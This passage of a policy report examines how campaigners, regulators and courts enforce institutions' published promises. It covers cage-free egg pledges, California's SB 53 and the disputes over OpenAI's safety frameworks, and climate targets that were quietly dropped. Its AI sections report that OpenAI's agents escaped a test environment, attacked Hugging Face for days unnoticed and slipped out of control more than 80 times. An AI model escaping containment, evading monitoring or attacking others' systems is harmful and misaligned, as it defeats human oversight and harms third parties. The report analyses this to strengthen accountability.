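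The fulfilment rates have two other limits. They count pledges rather than hens, so a café chain counts as much as Walmart. And a pledge usually counts as fulfilled once the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free. Some groups also ask suppliers or use outside audits, but much of the evidence still comes from the companies themselves.

### What happened to companies that missed

Walmart gave up on its deadline early, blaming customers and suppliers. Kroger followed, and Target waited until it could cite bird flu and high egg prices. Subway and Best Western still insisted in mid-2025 that they would finish on time, but hadn't published progress for years. Albertsons and Marriott published their progress but quietly removed the promise to reach 100%. EggTrack found that companies had postponed 61 of the 852 commitments it tracked, removed the date from 29 and withdrawn 50, about one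 in six in total.

Campaigners told Faunalytics that they would first offer to negotiate new dates and help with obstacles. Compassion in World Farming, for example, introduces companies to cage-free suppliers. If a company stalls, other groups campaign against it in public, so the company can talk to one group while another protests outside its shops.

#### Ahold Delhaize

Ahold Delhaize owns Food Lion, Stop & Shop, Hannaford and other American supermarket chains, with about 2,000 stores. In 2016 it promised to make its own-brand eggs cage-free by 2022, and in 2019 it promised the same for all its eggs by 2025. It missed both deadlines. In December 2024 it moved the second deadline to 2032.

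Campaigners responded with hundreds of protests and nearly a dozen undercover investigations of the company's suppliers. Sustainable Food Business' *Ahold Delhaize publishes cage-free timeline across US operations following activist pressure* adds that the company's employees questioned the delay. On March 3, 2026, the company published a roadmap, and the campaigners declared a victory. The table shows the targets in Ahold Delhaize USA's *Advancing Animal Welfare* (2026).

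| Year | Share of egg products on offer that are cage-free | Share of egg units sold that are cage-free |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 65% | 29% |
| 2026 | 75% | 35% |
| 2028 | 85% | 56% |
| 2030 | 90% | 70% |
| 2032 | 100% | 100% |

Sustainable Food Business reported only the first set of percentages, which makes the company look much further along than it is. A supermarket can raise those percentages by stocking more brands of cage-free eggs, even if most customers still buy caged ones. A grader needs sales figures to know how many hens have left cages. The sales targets also leave the hardest part until last, requiring a rise of 30 percentage points between 2030 and 2032.

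The roadmap didn't bring the end date forward. The company had already announced the 2032 deadline and the 70% target for 2030, and it made the 2032 goals subject to the rules of WIC, a federal food programme for low-income mothers and young children. The campaign's clearest gains were the milestones for 2026 and 2028 and shelf labels that identify cage-free eggs. The milestones let campaigners show that the company is behind schedule without waiting until 2032. Pressure may also have stopped the company from dropping the pledge, though nobody can know what it would otherwise have done.

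#### Who comes next

The Humane League, one of the groups in the campaign, urged Kroger and Target to follow Ahold Delhaize. Another, Animal Equality, has asked the public since June to press Kroger (Cervini, 2026, *Kroger sells eggs from extreme confinement*). The Humane League has also set up mass emails to executives at six companies, including Unilever, Aldi Süd and Norwegian Cruise Line. In *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, it accuses some of these companies of deleting their deadlines and others of no longer disclosing progress.

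Campaigners can't repeat the Ahold Delhaize effort against every company that breaks a promise. EggTrack alone lists more than 200 commitments that companies failed to meet by 2025, so a company may reasonably bet that nobody will campaign against it. A group with a small budget therefore does best to pick a target whose competitors are watching, and to keep going until the outcome is clear. If it loses interest halfway, the competitors learn that they can wait too.

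### What state laws and egg prices changed

Some of the progress would have happened without any pledge. Bollard and Buckland estimated that Walmart, Kroger, Target and four other laggards were each at least 25% cage-free, but conceded that this might be mainly due to laws in seven states that stopped them from selling caged eggs. A grader who gives a national supermarket credit for its sales in those states is partly measuring the effect of the laws. Reporting sales separately for states with and without a ban would be better.

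The state laws also provide a way to test companies' excuses. Target blamed its missed pledge on the higher price of cage-free eggs. At one of its Chicago stores, the cheapest cage-free dozen cost $4.69, compared with $2.99 for caged eggs. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. Bollard and Buckland found the same pattern at every other chain they checked and concluded that supermarkets were probably making a larger profit on cage-free eggs wherever they could also sell caged ones. They compared shelf prices at only one time, and their publisher, Open Philanthropy, funds animal advocacy. But anyone can check shelf prices, and a company that blames costs should be able to explain the difference.

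Bird flu made eggs scarce and expensive, but that was a better excuse for companies that had nearly met their cage-free pledges than for US Foods or Chick-fil-A, which had made little progress before the outbreak. In a survey of large American producers, 49% expected no shortage of cage-free eggs in 2025 or 2026, and nearly all the rest expected only brief shortages. High prices also weakened state bans on eggs from caged hens. Nevada's governor suspended the state's ban for 120 days, and Arizona's governor delayed hers by seven years.

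The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 13% to 45% in a decade. Researchers compared 44 countries over 13 years to separate the effect of corporate pledges from that of laws. Faunalytics reports that, after controlling for legislation, they found each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens kept cage-free, or 3.5 points per 100 pledges. This is better evidence than the case studies, although companies may be more likely to make pledges in countries where farmers are already going cage-free.

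Pledges can also make a law easier to pass. Harvey (2026) reports in *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming* that the European Union now plans to ban caged hens. A company that has paid to change its suppliers has a reason to support such a ban, because its competitors would then have to pay too. Compassion in World Farming asks companies with pledges to lobby for a ban.

### Oxfam's "Behind the Brands"

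Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, tried a broader version of the same approach. From 2013 to 2016 its "Behind the Brands" campaign scored the ten largest food and drink companies on seven subjects, including land rights, women and climate change. Oxfam chose the subjects and graded the companies' published policies, so the standard came from outside the companies. Nestlé led in 2013 with 54%, and Unilever had 49%. By 2016 Unilever led with 74%, and Nestlé had risen to 69%.

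Oxfam asked individual companies for one specific promise at a time, as Access Now did in its letters, rather than asking its supporters to campaign for a higher score. In 2013, for instance, it criticised Coca-Cola over land conflicts in the sugar trade, and that November the company promised zero tolerance for land grabs by its suppliers.

The scores measured policies, so they could rise before anything changed on a farm. Oxfam reviewed the companies in 2021 and found that they had done a fair amount at their headquarters but made much less progress in the countries that supply their ingredients. The cage-free trackers avoid some of this problem by reporting what share of a company's eggs is cage-free.

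### How investors have used scores

Investors used a scorecard more directly in 2020. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark grades large companies partly on how they look for human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. That March, 176 investors wrote to 95 companies that had scored zero on this part of the benchmark and asked them to improve. But sending the letter took little effort and did not require any of the investors to sell shares.

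The farm animal benchmark is less useful to investors. Food & Drink Technology's *BBFAW* reports that 135 companies received one of the two lowest ratings for their impact on animals and only three received a B. Such grades may describe the industry accurately, but a fund manager choosing between two food companies would need finer distinctions near the bottom, such as whether a company has met its last milestone.

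### When pressure works

Customers rarely punish a broken pledge unprompted. In a survey of one American grocery chain's customers, 46% said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if the store broke a cage-free promise. But in another survey, 56% of people who buy eggs didn't know whether their grocer had made one. People also tell pollsters they will do more than they actually do in shops, and 55% of the consumers in a study of egg prices wouldn't pay anything extra for cage-free eggs. A campaign therefore has to tell customers about the broken promise, and it probably succeeds more by worrying executives than by reducing sales.

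Executives have more to worry about if the public knows the brand. In the latest EggTrack figures, retailers average 93% and restaurants 90%, while catering and hospitality companies average only 68%. Few people who eat in an office canteen know which company runs it.

A promise is also easier to keep if a few people can carry it out. Hotel brands often let independent owners, or franchisees, use the brand's name and do their own buying. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* reports that in several markets the cage-free share at these hotels is 20 to 50 percentage points lower than at hotels the brand manages itself. Before accepting a brand's pledge, campaigners should ask whether it covers franchised hotels and who can make their owners comply.

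Most excuses for breaking a promise are weaker when a competitor has kept the same one. The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) uses Campbell's, PepsiCo and Hershey as examples. All three say that every egg they use is now cage-free, so a rival can't easily argue that the change is impossible.

That argument is less persuasive where supplies are scarce. Ten multinationals that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 have not confirmed doing so in Asia, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaign press release. IHG, the hotel company, reports that 99.2% of its American hotels met its commitment in 2025 and that none in Greater China did. Unilever reports 100% in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%. Some companies have responded to the shortage by paying for extra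 cage-free eggs elsewhere to offset the caged eggs they still use. A tracker should probably list these payments separately, because they help hens but don't fulfil a promise about the company's own eggs.

The Better Chicken Commitment has been hard for companies to keep. It sets five requirements for chickens raised for meat, including more space, less painful slaughter and slower-growing breeds. By February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 6% of the pledges due by 2025, and 76% of the companies with such pledges had published nothing about their progress. Higher production costs alone don't explain this. Faunalytics estimates the increase at 6% to 22% for the chicken standard and at least 8% to 19% for cage-free eggs, so the ranges overlap. The chicken standard also requires several changes at once, and producers particularly resist the new breeds. It is newer, and campaigners have spent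 less time on it.

Companies can also protect one another by retreating from a pledge together. The Humane League UK says several large British hospitality companies signalled a move away from the chicken commitment when they launched a joint body, the Sustainable Chicken Forum. Each could then present its retreat as an industry position, and campaigners had fewer compliant rivals to cite as examples.

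### Could the same campaigns work on AI companies?

Some animal campaigners argue that AI safety has respected research institutes and a few groups of street protesters, but few professional organisations that keep up pressure on one company until it accepts a specific demand. They think a company gives in when fighting a campaign would cost more than meeting the demand, and that this should apply to AI developers as well as supermarkets.

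The comparison holds in some respects. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and their chief executives can approve a safety measure without consulting franchisees. The companies have well-known brands, compete for the same staff and watch one another closely. If one publishes a full safety test, campaigners can ask the others why they haven't. Campaigners could also pressure a developer's business customers, as animal groups do when a company ignores them.

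The costs of keeping a pledge are less alike for food companies and AI developers. A food company can estimate what cage-free eggs will cost, and eggs are usually only one of its many ingredients. A developer that delays a model to finish its safety work may lose customers to a faster competitor, and it can't know how many. A campaign that asks for a long delay would therefore have to threaten enormous losses. But the race could also give campaigners leverage, because a developer that fears falling a month behind has more to lose from a staff revolt or a cancelled contract. The most promising demands are therefore those that cost little to meet. For example, six companies promised the White House they would hire an external auditor by December 31. An auditor costs a large developer very little, and if one company hires one on time, its rivals lose their excuse for being late.

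Most AI safety promises resemble the chicken commitment more than the cage-free egg pledges. They require several changes at once, experts haven't settled every standard, and outsiders can't easily check the results. The chicken commitment's 6% fulfilment rate is therefore a better guide to how a promise to "manage severe risks" will turn out than the 92% that early egg pledges reached.

Buyers of AI models also have less power than egg shoppers, who can usually find cage-free eggs on the same shelf as caged ones. Only a few developers make highly capable models, and if all of them skip the same safety test, switching achieves nothing. The harm is also harder to show. An undercover investigator can film a hen in a cage, but a skipped test leaves nothing to film, and its consequences may never appear or may appear all at once. Campaigners would depend on whistleblowers or on assessors inside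 the company to find out that it had broken its promise.

Missing a deadline also does a different kind of harm in AI than in food. If Ahold Delhaize becomes fully cage-free in 2032, seven years later than it promised, every hen after that will still benefit. But a safety test that a developer finishes after releasing a model can't protect the people who used the model in the meantime. The campaign against Ahold Delhaize took about 15 months after the postponement to obtain a roadmap, and an AI developer can release several models in that time. A watchdog that wants to influence a release would have to agree with its allies on how they will respond if the test results don't appear, and tell the company, before the release date.

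## Using the law: published promises that can be enforced

Campaigners can put pressure on a company that breaks a promise only for as long as they keep campaigning. A court can order the company to change and punish it for disobeying, but it won't enforce a promise merely because the company published it. Someone with the right to sue has to show that the promise misled people, was part of a contract, or was covered by a law that requires the company to keep it.

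### How a voluntary promise gains legal force

In the United States, published promises are usually enforced through the law against deceiving customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against a company for a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A company doesn't have to promise much about privacy or safety, but the FTC can treat any promise the company makes as a statement about its business.

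Google had promised in its privacy policy to ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose. When it launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, in February 2010, it used people's email contacts to build lists of followers that others could see. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a watchdog, complained to the FTC within days, and the FTC later charged Google with deception. Google settled in 2011, agreeing to run a privacy programme and to have outsiders audit it every two years for 20 years.

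Google paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. But the settlement meant that Google could be fined for a second one. In early 2012 Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford University, showed that Google was tracking people who used Apple's Safari browser, although Google had told them that Safari's default settings would prevent this. Google paid $22.5 million for violating the settlement. Neither Mayer nor the privacy group could punish Google, but they could compare a definite promise with what Google's products did.

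States have similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's unfair trade practices law, and Fortune (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. "Safe" is much vaguer than the words Google used, so Florida will probably have to argue about what it means.

A promise can also become part of a contract, which matters most at private universities. Marquette, a Catholic university, suspended the political scientist John McAdams after he criticised a graduate instructor on his blog. In 2018 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that Marquette had broken his contract, which guaranteed academic freedom. Students have a harder time enforcing promises, because although courts in some states treat parts of a student handbook as a contract, they often regard a general statement in favour of free expression as an aspiration. A watchdog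 that wants its campus ratings to help in court should therefore record where a college made each promise as well as what it promised.

Officials can also demand promises in return for an approval. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including a committee to review each model's safety.

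The table shows who can use the main kinds of law.

| Legal basis | Who can sue | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Federal deception law | The FTC | A statement likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private parties who have lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice |
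| Contract | Usually only the people who made the contract | The promise was part of the contract, and the institution broke it |
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general | The developer broke its own published framework or another duty in the law |

Watchdogs often struggle to sue over broken promises because they seldom have a contract with the institutions they grade or lose money when a promise is broken. But California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law if a company's practices threatened the organisation's existing mission and it spent resources responding, beyond those spent preparing to sue.

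Four nonprofits are now using that law against AI developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The fund filed it in November with Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, after a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers. The nonprofits want a court order, not damages. A scorecard organisation could bring a similar suit, but few readers would trust its grades of companies it was suing.

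### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes a developer's own safety plan legally binding. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a new approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the replacement "very light-touch" in *SB 53 (Wiener)*. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

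The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Mayer Brown (2025), some duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The central duty, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The words "comply with" matter most to a watchdog, because without them a company could satisfy the law by publishing a plan and ignoring it.

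The framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it reduces that risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading the developer's control. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments under the framework.

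The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely misreads its own framework can still break the duty to comply with it.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and can reach $1 million, CIO Dive reports. For a company that only just counts as large, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers the share is far smaller. The publicity and the risk of a court finding that the company broke its promise probably matter more than the fine. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A watchdog can send in evidence, but it can't make the attorney general act on it, and it can't find out why if nothing happens.

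New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), these developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

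### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how much harm they could help cause.

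*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

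The two readings lead to different questions:

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cyber risk | High cyber risk and long-range autonomy |
| What a grader has to find out | Whether OpenAI had the safeguards in place at release | Whether the model could work alone for long periods |
| Main difficulty | OpenAI says it never meant the rule this way | OpenAI has no definitive test for this ability |

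OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a safety policy, because a model that can find flaws in software but loses track of its task after an hour has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But that is a reason to change the rule, and SB 53 requires a company to follow the rule it has published. OpenAI explained the condition in the report on the model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. That seems right, because a promise hardly restricts a company that can decide what it means on the day it has to be kept.

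Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which had backed SB 53, wrote that he had read the documents and didn't find the criteria ambiguous. Neither he nor OpenAI is a neutral reader.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. This is only weak evidence, because even the best model can fall short of a threshold. The bigger problem is that OpenAI made the safeguards depend on something it can't measure well, then resolved the doubt in favour of releasing the model. A more cautious framework would require the safeguards until tests had ruled the ability out.

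The Midas Project has the better argument about timing, but neither side has proved its case about autonomy. A scorecard should record the promise as disputed rather than broken, print the clause next to both sides' interpretations, and lower the company's score for wording it admits was unclear.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including its new AI laws, but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Officials have not announced an SB 53 case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

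### The missing risk tiers

The second allegation depends less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI said in the framework it would assess each new model in four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a "risk tier" from one to three in each category, and it committed to different protective measures for each tier.

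OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published no tiers for any of them in any of the four categories, so 12 tiers are missing. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules under SB 53 and that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to safety and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

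That defence is plausible for cyber offence. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, so readers got a clear warning, though under a different name. A regulator might call the missing cyber tier a paperwork error.

It works badly for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, so no other rating can replace the missing tier. This was also the risk OpenAI had most reason to assess in the summer of 2026, since its agents had just broken out of a test environment.

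OpenAI could still argue that it promised only to assign the tiers, not to publish them, and that it assigned them privately. An outsider can't rule this out. But SB 53 requires a summary of the risk assessments with each new model, and a summary that leaves out the result is a poor one. OpenAI's argument is stronger for harmful manipulation, which may often fall outside the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. OpenAI could also dispute whether a preview and the subsequent full release count as two new models.

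On the public evidence, the Midas Project's case is good on loss of control, weaker on cyber offence and uncertain on manipulation. An official would have found the allegations more useful if the group had ranked them this way. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

The September complaint is still a better model for other watchdogs than the February one. Anyone can repeat the check by opening three system cards and looking for the tiers, without knowing how autonomous a model is. OpenAI could also answer the complaint quickly by publishing the tiers.

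### What California's attorney general did

California sued OpenAI two months after the September complaint, but the order of events and the lawsuit itself give little reason to credit the Midas Project.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project makes its first allegation |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data |
| By September 6 | Attorney General Rob Bonta announces an investigation into the attack |
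| September 14 | Fortune reports the second allegation |
| September 30 | Bonta serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| November 16 | Bonta sues OpenAI |

Bonta had already announced the investigation before the second allegation, so that allegation can't have started it. The first could have made his office more alert, but no official has said so. Shopifreaks reports that Bonta told Politico his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

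The subpoena, a legal demand for information, also concerned incidents rather than missing paperwork. The California Attorney General's press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) connects it to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. It also says the state is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. SB 53 is one of those laws, so a case under it could follow, but the press release doesn't announce one.

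#### The laws and statements behind the lawsuit

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code that lets officials act against a public nuisance, which is a harm to the community as a whole. Neither the title page nor the introduction mentions SB 53 or the Midas Project. Press accounts of the suit, including Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) and Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), don't mention them either.

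The suit does rely on OpenAI's promises, though. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight". He also cites its claims that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) secure enough to contain them. He calls these statements misleading and says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), one of these policies was the continuous monitoring called for in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project had based its first allegation on a different promise in the same framework.

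As evidence that OpenAI broke its word, Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days and that OpenAI, by its own account, found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. A company that constantly monitors its experiments should notice such an attack. OpenAI also told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that a watchdog could not have found in public documents.

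Bonta hasn't explained why he chose these laws. They probably suited the case better because they let him ask for a court order changing how OpenAI works and for the profits from the practices he objects to, while SB 53's main sanction is a penalty. Headwaters Wire reports that he also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000, so the court order would matter much more. Courts could count the violations differently, for example by the number of people misled.

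OpenAI disputes the suit. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps may reduce the risk of another attack, but they don't show that the company's earlier statements were true. The court has not yet decided whether those statements were true.

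Even a subpoena may not secure full disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". A watchdog would have to stop there, but the attorney general can ask a judge to order the company to hand over the rest. If the case goes that far, court filings could become the best available source on how OpenAI's practice compared with its promises.

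When watchdogs report on the lawsuit over OpenAI's promises, they should say that no watchdog is known to have caused it. Their dated copies of company statements could still help in such cases, because a deception claim starts with what the company said and when.

### Do binding promises become vaguer?

The September complaint was possible only because OpenAI had been specific. If a company writes, "We will assign every new model a tier for loss of control and publish it on the day of release," a missing tier proves that it broke the promise. If it writes, "We consider loss of control where appropriate," nobody can prove a breach. A lawyer who has to defend the company under SB 53 will therefore prefer the vaguer wording.

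SB 53 only partly prevents developers from reducing their legal exposure by promising less. Large developers have to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk and their protective measures, so they can't publish an empty document. But the law says only that the thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". OpenAI didn't have to promise tiers, and a competitor that promised none could not have broken the law by failing to honor them. Standards based on an institution's own promises usually favor those that promise less, and under SB 53 that can mean avoiding a fine.

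Another California law, AB 2013, offers some evidence that companies respond to legal duties with general language. It requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. LawAI, a legal research group, describes the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as apparently "high-level and general", particularly OpenAI's. The comparison is imperfect because companies treat training data as a trade secret, so they may have a stronger reason to be vague about it than about their safety plans.

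OpenAI's May framework, however, is evidence that a company will still make specific promises when the law can enforce them. OpenAI wrote down four categories and three tiers after SB 53 had taken effect, when its lawyers knew that the promises would bind it. The next version will be better evidence. If OpenAI keeps the tiers and starts to publish them, the law and the complaint may together have produced a better promise, but if it deletes them, it may have learned that specific promises are risky.

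Keeping promises voluntary wouldn't guarantee that they are clear. The Dumfries House Principles have no legal force and are vaguer than either of OpenAI's frameworks. The better remedy is to penalize vagueness as well as broken promises. A watchdog can mark companies on how definite their promises are and update the mark with each new framework. It can also ask in advance what an unclear clause means. If the Midas Project had asked OpenAI in January whether high cyber risk alone required the safeguards, a clear answer would have prevented the February dispute, and a refusal to answer would have been worth publishing.

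If an attorney general acts only when companies fail to follow details in their published frameworks, companies will learn to remove those details. The attorney general would give them a reason to be clear by also objecting to frameworks too vague to comply with.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been sincere, but a company facing an investigation also has an obvious reason to support regulation, particularly if it would bind competitors.

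The two Midas Project disputes suggest some modest amendments. California could require each framework to state what triggers each safeguard, and forbid developers from relying on a new interpretation until they have published it as a change to the framework. It could also require developers to publish a table with every new model, listing each promise in the framework and how they kept it. With such a table, OpenAI would have had to fill in the loss-of-control row for Astra or leave it visibly blank.

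None of this would tell the state whether the table was true. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, addresses that problem. Under SB 53, companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies say. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make early. It also says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or California's emergency services office, which receives the incident reports. That gives the report practical knowledge but makes it less independent of the people it advises.

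So far California has mostly trusted developers instead of checking on them. SB 53 has no audit requirement like the one in Illinois, and the state learned about the 80 losses of control by investigating after an attack became public. Annual audits would help if auditors could compare a company's framework with its internal records and publish which promises it had kept. If they could report only that the company had a suitable process, a developer could pass the audit with the loss-of-control tier still missing.

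## Responding when institutions weaken, delay or abandon a promise

A company that expects to break a promise can often change the promise first. Suppose it promised ten safety measures, carried out six and then deleted the other four from its website. Its score against its current promises would rise from 60% to 100%, although its conduct hadn't changed.

Institutions have six main ways out of a promise, and they often combine them.

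| Way out | Example | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Miss the date in silence | Most companies that missed an emissions target for 2020 didn't admit it in their sustainability reports | Nothing, unless someone kept the old target |
| Redefine a term | Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from a security standard in 2025 | A small change of wording |
| Add a condition | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a risky model without them | A promise that looks much the same but is longer |
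| Withdraw openly | Anthropic replaced its promise to pause in 2026 | An announcement, usually with reasons |
| Stop publishing | Hundreds of companies stopped mentioning their 2020 emissions targets | A gap in a series of reports |
| Leave the ranking | Large companies stopped taking part in an index of LGBTQ workplace policies | A missing name |

Openly abandoning a promise is more honest than quietly weakening or delaying it, but it is also easier to criticise. A watchdog has to avoid giving institutions a reason to prefer the quieter options.

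### Emissions targets that disappeared

The best evidence on promises that are quietly abandoned comes from climate targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. They took the targets from CDP, which collects environmental data from companies, and kept only those that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

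| Outcome | What the company told CDP | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Met | It had reached the target | 633 (60.8%) |
| Failed | It was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had fallen short | 88 (8.5%) |
| Disappeared | It stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having met it | 320 (30.7%) |

A grader who counted only the targets with a reported outcome would find that companies met 88% of them. Counting the vanished targets as unmet lowers the rate to 61%. The true rate is probably in between, because some companies had replaced the 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year. The researchers could work out the result for some of the vanished targets from the companies' own emissions figures, and companies would have missed 63% of these. If the same was true of all 320 vanished targets, about 290 companies in total missed their targets, more than three times as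 many as reported doing so.

Finnair's target disappeared in a typical way. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements didn't mention the target in 2020, and the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them. The companies that failed hadn't set harder targets than the others. In the energy industry, only two companies reported a failure, but 39% stopped mentioning their targets, so a table of admitted failures would have made the industry look unusually reliable.

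#### What failure cost

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, and 16 of those used explicit words such as "missed". Journalists covered three of the 88 failures and none of the 320 disappearances. The researchers found no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Environmental ratings didn't fall either, except that one agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

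Announcing the targets, on the other hand, had improved the companies' environmental ratings and long-term media sentiment. Companies therefore benefited from setting a target and usually faced no penalty for missing it. Those that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, which may mean they had noticed that missing a target rarely had consequences.

The three companies whose failures reached the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted them in their own reports. The shares of FedEx and Kraft Heinz did about 4% and 6% worse than expected around the time of the articles, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. These two cases offer limited support for the researchers' worry that the public may punish companies that admit failure more than those that hide it.

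The study relies on companies' own reports. It also leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether, so it may undercount the disappearances. Many more targets will fall due in the next few years. Jones (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and considers many of the targets at risk. Saving copies of the targets now would help anyone who wants to grade them in 2030.

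### Why criticism can produce silence

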